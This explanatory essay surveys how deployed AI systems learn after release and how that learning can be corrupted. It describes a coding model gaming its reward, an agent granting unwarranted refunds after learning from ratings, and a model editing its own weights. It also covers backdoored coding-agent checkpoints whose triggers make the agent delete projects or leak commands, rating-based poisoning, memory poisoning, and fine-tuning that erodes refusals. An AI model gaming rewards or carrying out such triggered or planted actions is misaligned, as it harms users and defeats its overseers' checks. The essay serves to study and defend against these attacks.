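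The mathematics also explains why Cursor releases checkpoints so often. Training needs to know which way to move the weights θ to increase the average reward J, and a standard result gives the direction:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the suggestion, R is the reward and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the model makes that suggestion. The average E must be over suggestions from the current weights. Once training has changed the weights, the old data come from a different model, and the formula no longer strictly applies to them. Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to users to get fresh data, so release is part of the training process. When Jackson and colleagues described the system, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, with Tab handling over 400 million requests a day.

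In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar process for Cursor's Composer, a model that acts as an agent to read files, run commands and edit code across a project. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor's servers turn billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, and a training program uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights. The company then tests the new checkpoint, including on its own CursorBench, for significant losses of ability. If the results are good, the checkpoint goes to users and the process starts again.

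One round takes about five hours, so running continuously would produce more than thirty checkpoints a week. Most providers release a new model only every few months, according to the Tab post. The measured gains are modest. When Cursor tried the method on Composer 1.5 with live users, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Composer also learned some ways to collect reward without helping anyone, and Cursor caught at least one of them through monitoring.

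A single user probably has little influence on Composer in everyday situations, where thousands of other people react to the same sort of edit. The objective is noisy, and Jackson and colleagues need large batches of data to make any progress. In unusual situations a few people might have much more influence, as the few marked messages did in the spam filter. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. That would limit how many users a bad lesson could affect, but it would leave fewer other users to outweigh it.

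### Memories, documents and home-made tools

The remaining routes do not change the model's weights. Some of the text in an assistant's memory comes from the user ("I'm allergic to nuts"), but the assistant may also write some of it. For example, Google lists chat summaries and "personalized insights" among the content that its Gemini apps generate.

Companies are also expanding what an assistant can remember. In August 2026 OpenAI announced an optional feature called Computer History, which lets ChatGPT record the apps and websites a person uses, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026). Google's notice covers information from connected third-party services and from pages open in the user's browser. As an assistant stores more of this material, strangers can add more to its memory, because other people wrote the web pages and emails it draws on.

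A document store serves a similar purpose for an organisation. When an employee asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages in the store and adds them to the model's input along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An employee or intruder who edits the travel policy in the store can therefore change what the assistant tells everyone about travel, even if the model itself is frozen.

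Some agents also save procedures for later use. An agent that has worked out how to compile a monthly report might store the steps as written instructions or as a small program, often called a skill. A flaw in such a program is a borderline case of a learned vulnerability, because it may be an ordinary bug, but nobody at the vendor wrote the code and it did not exist at release. Pacchiardi and colleagues count stored skills as external storage, but they group changes to an agent's own architecture, such as the way its models are connected, with changes to weights. A saved workflow seems more like a memory when it needs repair, because an engineer can open the file, read it and remove the bad step.

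How far a stored flaw spreads depends on who shares the memory. Most assistants keep a separate memory for each user, so a false entry misleads only one person. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that goals and values could pass between copies of a language model through shared memory banks. If an organisation gives fifty agents one memory so that they can avoid repeating each other's mistakes, a bad lesson learned by one agent can also spread to the others.

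### Why a memory is easier to remove than a change in weights

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a harmful document that a model retrieves can be deleted, but removing a harmful pattern that training has put into the weights requires altering the weights themselves. The essay likens this to brain surgery, and nobody can yet do it reliably.

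Even if a company records every update, it can't always fully remove the effect of a bad one by subtracting it, because the bad update may have caused later ones. The spam filter began with weights of 1 and 0, and the attacker's marked message changed them to 0 and −1. The damaged filter then misclassified a normal spam message, and the resulting correction changed the weights to 1 and −1. If the company now reverses the marked message's update by adding 1 to each weight, the weights become 2 and 0, because the later correction is still in place. If the marked message had never arrived, the filter would have classified the normal message correctly and the weights would have stayed at 1 and 0.

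The leftover in this filter is harmless because any positive first weight will work. In a large model it may not be harmless, because every later update starts from weights that the bad one altered. A company can restore a checkpoint from before the bad material arrived, but it then loses everything useful the model has learned since. For Composer at full speed, going back one day would discard four or five updates. Retraining such a system without the bad examples is difficult, because the good examples are also reactions to what the affected checkpoints did.

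Privacy settings have the same problem. A user who turns off training in Claude, Anthropic's assistant, stops the company from using old and new chats in future training runs. But Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that the data remain in models already trained and in training already under way. By contrast, Axios reports that many services let users see what is stored about them and delete particular memories, sometimes just by asking the chatbot.

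Deleting a memory isn't always a complete repair either. The agent may already have sent an email because of it, or copied it into a summary that remains. If the company has already trained on the conversation, deleting the memory doesn't change the weights. Google keeps chats for up to three years if its human reviewers have read them, even after the user deletes them from the account. Still, someone who finds a bad entry can at least check that it has gone.

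### Which companies train on conversations?

By late 2026, training on consumer conversations was normal practice. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported in September that most major chatbots do this by default, and *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as collecting conversations to improve their answers.

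The companies' terms differ in how much choice they give users about training on their conversations. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Data sharing is on by default for free accounts and the paid Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Google trains its models on Gemini chats while a setting called Keep Activity is on. Microsoft trains on conversations with the consumer version of Copilot unless users opt out. Anthropic began asking users of its Free, Pro and Max plans for permission to train on their conversations in August 2025, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

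Tom's Guide's *I checked the privacy settings of every major AI chatbot* found that Meta can train on conversations with Meta AI and on public posts, and that Americans have no simple way to refuse. People in the EU and the UK can lodge a formal objection. xAI uses conversations with Grok and public posts on the social network X, so someone who has never used Grok may have helped to train it. A separate setting on X controls the use of those posts.

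Rating a response can override a user's earlier choice to opt out of training. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Google does something similar with feedback submitted while Keep Activity is off, and includes up to 24 hours of earlier chats. Anthropic stores the full conversation behind a rating for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* (2026).

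OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft don't train on business customers' data by default, which suits customers who worry about secrets. The drawback for security is that the firms that could be held to a contract contribute little, while much of the material comes from consumer accounts, some of which anyone can open for free. It is unclear from these terms how much of that material passes the companies' filters and ends up in training. A statement that a company "may" use a conversation is weak evidence that any particular conversation changed a model's weights.

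### Does any released model learn continuously?

No large provider appears to have released a general-purpose chatbot whose weights change while people talk to it. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT learns from conversations is compatible with this, since it could refer to periodic retraining, in which a conversation can affect only a later version. The Oxford essay, published in January 2026, said that continual learning at scale had not arrived for the most advanced models and was still fairly far off. In May, Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise described changes to weights after release as a research topic, while memory features were already in wide use.

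Both accounts understate what was already happening in narrower products. The Oxford essay illustrates the future with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change as users accept or reject its suggestions. Four months earlier, Cursor had released a Tab model that learned from the same kind of feedback. The remaining difference is that CodeBot changes while it is serving users, whereas Cursor trains a checkpoint separately and then swaps it in. Composer's weights also stay fixed between releases. This may not matter much to someone who uses Composer all week, but it gives the company a fixed version to test and an earlier one to go back to.

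Other companies are doing similar work. MVTec, which makes image-recognition software for factories, added a feature for adapting models to changing production conditions. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) described it in June as continual learning. In November, Noeri raised $110 million to help businesses build AI systems that improve themselves over time (Wheatley, 2026, *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve*).

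Researchers have let a model edit its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems and a way to test changes. The model wrote small programs that altered the weights directly, without the usual training procedure. In the eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems, it withdrew its edit in five and submitted an edit in three. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points. It was a single uniform change to one type of setting throughout the network, after which fewer answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. Smaller models from the same family did badly: one made no edit, one withdrew edits that had ruined its answers, and one submitted an edit that cut its accuracy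 from 47.5% to zero.

In the same experiment, a model partly repaired a damaged copy of itself by editing specific weights, but the damage was easier to detect than a learned flaw might be. Fan and colleagues had replaced eight rows of one matrix in the copy with noise, which reduced its accuracy on new mathematics problems to zero. The undamaged model found the matrix and capped its extreme values, along with some in other matrices. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the original. The noise included a value 1,397 times as large as the matrix's typical weight, while no other matrix of the kinds the model examined had a value above about 162 times its typical weight. A learned flaw might not stand out like that, and the damaged copy, unlike a model with a backdoor, did very badly on ordinary problems.

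## What can an attacker teach a system that is already in use?

Spammers had a reason to corrupt learning systems long before chatbots were common, because many spam filters train on the mail that spammers send. At a spam conference at MIT in January 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming showed how to use one learning filter to find extra words that would get a message past another. This was closer to evasion than to poisoning, because the words relied on what the second filter had already learned.

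In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed more clearly that outsiders could teach a filter the wrong thing. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, they made the open-source filter SpamBayes useless by supplying 1% of its training messages. They filled spam with ordinary words, so the filter learned to treat legitimate mail as spam. Checking the labels wouldn't have helped, because the messages really were spam. The paper also showed that an attacker could block one particular message. For example, a company could keep a rival's bid from a customer by sending the customer spam containing words the bid was likely to use.

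Chatbot companies also train on material from strangers, and the thumbs-up button is the easiest way for a stranger to contribute.

### Ratings from an ordinary account

A company that trains on ratings usually pools them from many users and adjusts one model to give more of the answers people liked and fewer of those they disliked. This is called preference training, and whatever the model learns from it reaches everyone who uses the next version. Developers have tended to consider it low-risk because one person's ratings should be outweighed by everyone else's, and because many researchers believed preference training changes a model's tone and manners but not its knowledge.

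In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions. Their attacker has an ordinary account and can only send messages and rate the answers. Because the model writes the answers, the attacker can't submit a false statement directly as a training example and has to get the model to produce it first. The attacker therefore has the model choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives the false one a good rating whenever it appears.

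Rating has the most effect on an answer that the model gives about half of the time. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p and the true one otherwise. If p is tiny, the attacker hardly ever sees the false answer and so has nothing to reward. If p is close to 1, the attacker can reward it constantly, but the answer can't become much more likely than it already is. In the simplest version of such training, each reward shifts the balance between the two answers by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and the attacker gets to give one in a share p of the attempts. The average effect per attempt is then proportional to

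p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. The training methods in *LLM Hypnosis* are more complicated, but the attack relies on the same principle.

Getting the models close to even odds of giving the false statement was easy. GPT-5 gave it 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%. The researchers used GPT-5 only for this check. They ran the main training experiments on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, and repeated them on Qwen, which is about the same size.

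In the standard experiment, Zephyr trained on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 of these, a poisoning rate of 10%, and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. One false claim was that the wag, an invented animal, lives in the African jungle. Before the attack, Zephyr chose false statements about invented animals in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it chose them in 51%, or in 65% if the attacker's rated conversations had also included the question that other people would later ask. Unlike the attacker's prompts, the test questions didn't ask for a random choice, so what the model learned from the attacker also affected its answers in normal conversations.

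Hillel and colleagues also tested a more privileged attacker, who could write training examples directly. With the same number of poisoned examples, Zephyr chose the false statement in 97% of the multiple-choice questions and produced it in 93% of its answers to open questions. Its score on a short test of general ability fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. The attacks through ratings affected general ability just as little, so a company that checked only for a loss of ability would have released the model.

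The researchers taught Zephyr three kinds of content through ratings:

| Content | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 51% to 65% false, up from 5% | The model kept to its original answers |
| False financial news | 80.7% false, up from 34% | The model kept to its original answers |
| Insecure code | 53% insecure | 60% insecure |

The multiple-choice results make the attack look stronger than it is, because people who ask a chatbot about the stock market don't give it two headlines to choose from. On open questions about animals and news, Zephyr still gave its original answers when up to 40% of the training examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, 16% of answers contained false statements, compared with 93% when an attacker had privileged access and used 200 examples. An attacker who can only influence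 a model through ratings therefore faces a serious obstacle in teaching it a new fact.

It was much less of an obstacle with code. The insecure programs fetched data from a financial website without checking that the site was genuine, which would let someone on the same network read or alter the data. The programs work with or without the check, and the model could already write both versions before the attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than overriding its knowledge. This seems right, and it is worrying because models learn many bad programming habits from public code.

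Honest ratings from other users did little to protect the model. In the experiments with false news, 100 poisoned examples had a statistically significant effect. The model still chose the false headline 73% of the time when the researchers mixed in 10,000 ordinary examples. This fits what Souly and colleagues found in pretraining, where 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of very different sizes.

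There are good reasons to doubt that 200 ratings would have the same effect on a commercial chatbot. Hillel and colleagues assembled the records of ratings themselves rather than attacking a live service. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. An obvious one would be a limit on how many similar conversations each account can contribute. The training method matters too. Most of the results come from KTO, which learns from single ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the reported effect was only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the effect with KTO, but it looks much weaker. Still, the experiments show that someone with no special access can change how a model behaves for other people, at least when the model is small and its developer trains on unfiltered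 ratings.

### Training data and checkpoints for coding agents

An attacker who can supply whole training examples doesn't have to wait for the model to make a mistake. Companies give attackers this opportunity when they fine-tune an agent on data from the internet or replace its model with a version fine-tuned by a stranger. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November post on Microsoft's security blog, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

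An attacker who poisons a training dataset needs no access to the victim. The attacker contributes examples to an open dataset that developers trust, and each example pairs a harmless-looking trigger with a harmful action. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* compares this to slipping something toxic into a cake's ingredients. Attackers can also get bad examples into the training data without touching the dataset. Developers often have a strong model carry out tasks and then train a smaller one to imitate it, so an attacker can tamper with the websites or tools that the strong model uses.

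Researchers at Northeastern University and Microsoft, three of whom also worked on the blog post, tested the checkpoint route in detail in *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 9 billion weights, small enough for people to run on their own machines. In their scenario, the attacker publishes the resulting checkpoint as an improved coding model and has no further control over it.

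Most of the training data was records of about 2,400 coding tasks that a larger model had solved correctly. The researchers added either 600 or 1,200 poisoned records, in which the agent comes across a trigger while working, for example in a file, and runs a harmful command. Each poisoned record had a clean partner without the trigger or the command, which taught the model to respond only to the trigger. Each harmful command deleted the project, leaked every command the user ran, or opened the computer to remote control. An ordinary request can set off the backdoor, such as asking the agent to list the unfinished work in a project, if one of the files contains the trigger.

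On tasks from the same collection as the training data, the attack worked in 86% to 100% of attempts. Syros and colleagues then put the trigger into five well-known open-source projects that the models had not trained on. The attack worked in 84% to 95% of attempts on these projects with 1,200 poisoned records, and in 33% to 63% with 600. In a separate test of one of the commands, the attack never worked on the unfamiliar projects with 240 or fewer poisoned records. Without the trigger, the models ran the harmful command in only one of the twelve combinations of model, command and number of poisoned records, and in 5% of trials for that combination.

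These amounts of poison are closer to the 750 examples that the fine-tuned agents in *SilentCall* required than to the few dozen that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages.

The poisoned records also needed to include reasoning, which current coding agents write out before they act. This text openly acknowledged the trigger and the command, and when the researchers left it out, success on the unfamiliar projects fell from 95% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84% to zero for the larger one. Anyone who reads the reasoning at the right moment could therefore spot the attack, though the agent's closing message to the user may mention only the task it was asked to do. This protection may not last, since Syros and colleagues suggest that attackers could combine this method with one from earlier work, in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked entirely harmless.

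Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary programming. The smaller model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1% on a benchmark of real software problems and from 31.0% to 24.1% on a set of terminal tasks. The researchers then trained it on ordinary tasks with twelve steps of reinforcement learning. Its scores rose to 40.9% on the software problems and 35.6% on the terminal tasks, the second of which was higher than the original model's, so a programmer comparing scores might well have chosen the poisoned model. The attack success rate also rose slightly, from 94.8% to 96.2%.

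The larger model recovered less. Its score on the software problems was 54.3% before the attack, 47.4% with the backdoor and 47.3% after 22 steps of reinforcement learning. Syros and colleagues attribute much of the remaining loss to tasks that ran out of time. Without those tasks, the score is 57.9%, compared with 59.2% for the original model. However, a customer would probably notice an agent that often fails to finish.

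*Kerkoporta* provides direct evidence only about checkpoints, because its attacker runs all of the training. Still, the backdoor was already in place after the first stage, which is ordinary fine-tuning, so a customer who innocently fine-tuned the same model on the same records would presumably get the same backdoor. Syros and colleagues cite a finding that small coding models lose about five points when developers fine-tune them on clean data, so the drop in performance might not arouse suspicion.

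However, a customer who looked at the data would have a good chance of noticing the attack, whereas a downloaded checkpoint contains nothing comparable to read. In the stronger version of the attack, a quarter of the records are poisoned, counting the clean partners in the total, and every poisoned record mentions the trigger. Someone who read twenty records at random would have a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one poisoned record.

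Coding models run inside a separate program that gives them access to files and commands. If a security team tests a checkpoint in one such program and its programmers use another, the test may not reveal the backdoor even if it happens to include the trigger. The researchers had prepared their poisoned records with Claude Code, and the attack succeeded there in 97% of attempts for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. The figures were 74% and 77% in a program called Pi, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex. The researchers also built versions that reacted to the trigger only when a certain Claude Code tool was available. With the tool present, the attack succeeded in 63% of attempts for the smaller model and 95% for the larger. It never succeeded with the tool removed or in Pi.

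Hu and colleagues poisoned the pretraining text, so the developer released an agent that already had the flaw. In *Kerkoporta*, the original Qwen models are clean, and the system in use becomes vulnerable when its owner installs the new checkpoint. The owner can undo that by going back to the old checkpoint, if somebody suspects the new one and still has a copy of the old one.

### False records in an agent's memory

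An attacker can poison an agent's memory without training the model. Suppose a stranger emails a user to say that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the user's assistant summarises the email and saves the claim as a fact. Three weeks later, the user asks the assistant to prepare the month's payments. A search program picks out the few saved records that most resemble the request, including the false bank account, and adds them to the model's input. The account now appears next to genuine notes about the user's business, possibly without any indication that it came from a stranger, and the model has no particular basis for treating it as false.

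David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the company Conscia, says in an interview with O'Flaherty (2026), *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, that a planted fact may take effect weeks later, in a conversation "the attacker has nothing to do with". He says this delay makes the attack harder to trace than an ordinary prompt injection, where hostile text misleads an assistant during a single session.

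Early research on memory poisoning assumed that the attacker had a lot of access. In AgentPoison, a well-known attack from 2024, the attacker writes malicious records directly into the agent's memory and must also get a trigger into later questions. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, objected that attackers can often do neither. Their own attack, MINJA, uses only questions that any user can ask.

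One attack was tested on agents that save each question with the reasoning that answered it, and later use similar records as examples. One of these agents looked up hospital records. The attacker asked it about one patient and falsely claimed that this patient's data were now under another patient's number. The agent repeated the claim in its reasoning and saved the result. The attacker then asked again several times, spelling out less of the claim each time, because the earlier records now supplied the rest. Eventually the memory contained normal-looking questions about the first patient, with reasoning that led to the second. When an honest user asked for the first patient's prescription, the agent found these records, followed their example and looked up the second patient.

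Dong and colleagues tried this with nine pairs of patients, medicines, products or terms in each setting. They counted an injection as successful if the agent produced the false reasoning in response to the attacker's question. The attack success rate is the share of honest users' later questions that the agent answered with the false reasoning.

| Agent and model | What the attack changed | Successful injections | Attack success rate |
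|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records (GPT-4) | Which patient the agent looked up | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Hospital records (GPT-4) | Which medicine it looked up | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping (GPT-4) | Which product it looked for | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | Which product it looked for | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| General questions (GPT-4) | Which answer it chose | 100% | 68.9% |
| General questions (GPT-4o) | Which answer it chose | 100% | 68.9% |

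In the hospital and shopping tests, the agents handled unrelated questions about as well as before. The general question-answering agent scored ten points lower on such questions, probably because the false records took up space that useful examples would have filled.

The attacker could thus nearly always get a false record into memory, but whether the agent acted on it depended on what else was there. In the main experiments, the memory began with four honest records or none, and honest users added only 30 to 50 questions during the attack. When the researchers raised the number of honest questions from 25 to 100 in the test with patient numbers, the attack success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. In the tests with medicines and products, it stayed above 80%. Dong and colleagues think the questions about patients were so alike that the search program often picked honest records instead of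 false ones. A busy hospital would accumulate far more than 100 records, so the results for patients probably overstate the danger there.

This differs from training, where adding clean data often failed to reduce the effect of poisoned data. An agent reads only a few records for each task, three to five in these experiments, so honest records can take the place of false ones.

MINJA also depends on the attacker and the victim sharing one memory. Dong and colleagues argue that this is common, but the ChatGPT setting they cite as an example, "Improve the model for everyone", controls whether OpenAI may train on a user's content. It doesn't give one user's assistant access to another user's memories. They also point out that an attacker could take over someone's account, but anyone who has done that can cause plenty of harm without poisoning a memory. The attack is most realistic inside an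 organisation whose staff or customers all use one agent, where the attacker could be an employee.

Filtering the questions didn't solve the problem. When Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to look for the specific trick used against the hospital agent, it caught 261 of the 270 attack questions aimed at that agent but none of the 225 aimed at the other agents. When told more broadly to flag anything risky, it caught some of those 225, but it also flagged 34 of 50 honest questions in one of the hospital tests.

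*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that takes much less effort. The attacker needed only one interaction with the agent and had no direct access to read or edit its memory. That interaction planted a record with two parts. One made the search program likely to find the record when a certain topic came up, and the other steered the answer. The paper reports that the attack worked reliably with several memory systems and models, kept working as the memory's contents changed, and did not affect answers on other topics.

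### Attempts on real products

Researchers ran nearly all of these experiments on systems they had set up themselves, but memory poisoning has also worked on a commercial product in a demonstration. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to save false memories by having it read material he had prepared. In one test it recorded that its user was 102 years old and believed the Earth was flat. He later planted an instruction that made the ChatGPT app for Mac send copies of new conversations to a server he controlled. OpenAI blocked the route the data took out of the app. Rehberger was attacking his own account, so no customer was harmed.

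Companies have tried something similar for profit. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's assistant with a message already filled in. The message asks for a summary, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers found more than 50 such messages from 31 companies, which were targeting real users and aimed to influence their assistants' later recommendations.

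Spammers have tried to corrupt the training data of a deployed filter, much as Nelson and colleagues foresaw. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that spammers regularly reported large amounts of spam as legitimate to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

Whether these cases count as confirmed incidents depends on the definition. If an attempt is enough, there are at least four against Gmail and another 31 by the companies with the buttons. A stricter definition would require evidence that a hostile outsider supplied the material, that a released product learned from it, and that the product then treated somebody else differently. None of the cases described here clearly meets it. Bursztein and Microsoft documented attempts but did not establish how many worked. Rehberger's attack worked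 but had no victim, and Tay qualifies only if it learned from its abusers, which is doubtful.

That tally covers a few well-known cases, and the true number of incidents could be much higher because a successful attack of this kind is hard to notice from outside. If an assistant recommends a certain accountant because of a planted memory, the recommendation looks like any other, and the user has no reason to report it.

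## Can ordinary refinement weaken a system that nobody attacks?

Fine-tuning a chatbot on harmless material can make it more willing to help with harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, demonstrated this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2. They trained each model on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and then sent it 330 requests that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the share scoring 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on other collections of everyday material had similar effects.

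This can happen because a model has no separate compartment for safety. Its tendency to refuse depends on the same weights as everything else it does, and fine-tuning adjusts those weights for another purpose. In slightly simplified form, the goal is to find the change Δθ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where θ stands for the original weights, uᵢ is a user's message and aᵢ is the answer the developer wants. If every message is harmless, the sum has no term for harmful ones. A change that makes the answers slightly better and ruins the refusals therefore counts as an improvement.

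Two weights are enough to illustrate this. Suppose a model complies with a request with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(b − r·h))

where h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. With b = 2 and r = 5, it complies with 88% of harmless requests and 5% of harmful ones. A developer now fine-tunes it on harmless requests that it ought to answer. Because h is 0 in all of them, r stays at 5. But b keeps rising, since −log p goes on falling as the probability approaches 100%. By the time b reaches 5, the model complies with 99% of harmless requests and 50% of harmful ones. In the spam filter, the trouble lay in a weight that normal mail never touched. Here it comes from a weight that harmless and harmful requests share.

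Nobody can identify such a weight in a real language model. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models partly forget their safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against it. Mixing examples of refusals into the new data helps only partly. Adding 250 of them to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of worst responses after training from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000, the share was 22.1%, still four times the original level. These are old models, and the harmless data did much less damage than deliberately harmful data, ten examples of which raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of worst responses from 1.8% to 88.8%.

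### Agents that learn from their own work

An agent that improves itself can develop the same problem without a developer choosing any data. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the term misevolution for unintended harm caused by an agent's own learning. They examined four parts of an agent that can change in use: the model, the memory, the tools it writes for itself, and the workflow (how it orders its steps and combines its answers). They tested how existing methods for improving each part's performance affected safety.

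| What changed | How the agent improved itself | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained on problems it had written | Refusals of 160 requests for malicious software | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Model | An agent practised using a computer on harder and harder tasks | Risky tasks completed unsafely | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | A coding agent saved strategies from earlier work | Refusals of the same 160 requests | 99.4% | 54.4% |
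| Tools | Agents wrote tools for one task and reused them in another | Unsafe second tasks, average of eight models | No comparison | 65.5% |
| Workflow | A program searched for better ways to combine a model's answers | Refusals of the same 160 requests | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The memory result is the most surprising, because the model's weights did not change. The agent, which ran on the largest coding model in the Qwen3 series, saved strategies from three rounds of learning on 50 ordinary software problems. Shao and colleagues then gave the model these strategies with the requests for malicious software. It had refused 159 of the 160 requests without the strategies but refused only 87 with them. The number of successful attacks rose from one to 33. In the other 40 cases with the strategies, the agent neither refused nor produced what the researchers counted as a success.

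The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the notes, because the agent was also instructed to use them to complete the current task, and that instruction might discourage refusals by itself. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat the notes only as a reference and to decide independently, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%.

A later experiment removes part of this doubt. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models memories that came only from harmless tasks, and all seven became less safe. On a set of harmful web-browsing tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% without memories and 51% with them, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet went from 17% to 22%. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o carried out 38% and Claude 17%. So the content of the memories matters, and the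 longer prompt does not explain the result.

Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories described how to complete a task, and reading several such successes before each new task seems to make an agent readier to act. Giving the agent more of these memories made it less safe, although each memory was harmless. Some of the increase in unsafe responses, however, occurred because the agent had become more capable. In a test with household tasks, up to 39% of a model's new failures came mainly from memories that helped it format its output correctly, which let it complete harmful tasks it would previously have failed. When the researchers let agents store their refusals too, the agents became safer but also began refusing harmless requests.

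Shao and colleagues trained two models for 200 steps on problems the models had created themselves, tested them every ten steps, and found that their safety declined gradually. Four finished models of the same type lost between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points on a general test of harmful requests. But the two coding models among them had refused less than a third of requests for malicious software even before this training.

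A simulated customer-service agent changed more abruptly. It behaved steadily for more than 50 rounds of conversation, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. It learned from its records to associate refunds with good ratings, and its conduct got much worse.

The improved workflow looks innocent. The model writes three answers, and a final step picks one. For a harmful request, the final step tended to prefer the more detailed answer, which was often the more dangerous one. Rough arithmetic shows what this does to refusals. If each attempt refuses with a probability of 36.3%, independently of the others, and the final step never picks a refusal when it has an alternative, the system refuses only if all three attempts do:

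0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

Shao and colleagues measured 5.6%. The close match may be partly luck, because attempts at the same request are not independent. Still, the calculation shows how a system can lose most of its refusals while the model inside it stays as cautious as before.

The tool result is weaker evidence of erosion, because there is no earlier figure to compare it with and models often write insecure code anyway. In about half of the unsafe cases, the saved tool itself had a flaw, which can recur each time the tool is reused. In the rest, the agent used a sound tool carelessly. One agent wrote a tool that made customer records anonymous by removing names and telephone numbers, then later used it on medical records, where age and postcode can still identify a patient.

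Shao and colleagues tested research agents on benchmarks, using models available in September 2025. The main tool test had only 25 pairs of tasks, and other AI models did much of the judging. The results show that self-improvement can erode safety in several ways, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens in products, whose developers may have added safeguards that these agents lacked.

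### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one field can make it misbehave in others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, and it began to give hostile answers about subjects unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the work: after training on 6,000 such examples, the model might praise dictators or recommend crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as teaching material for a security course.

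*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from the failure Qi and colleagues found. A model with weakened refusals does harmful things when asked, while a model with emergent misalignment may do them in reply to an innocent question. The training data that cause emergent misalignment are also much less ordinary, because few companies would knowingly fine-tune a model on thousands of insecure programs. A company could do something similar by accident, though, for example by training on its own old code without checking it for flaws.

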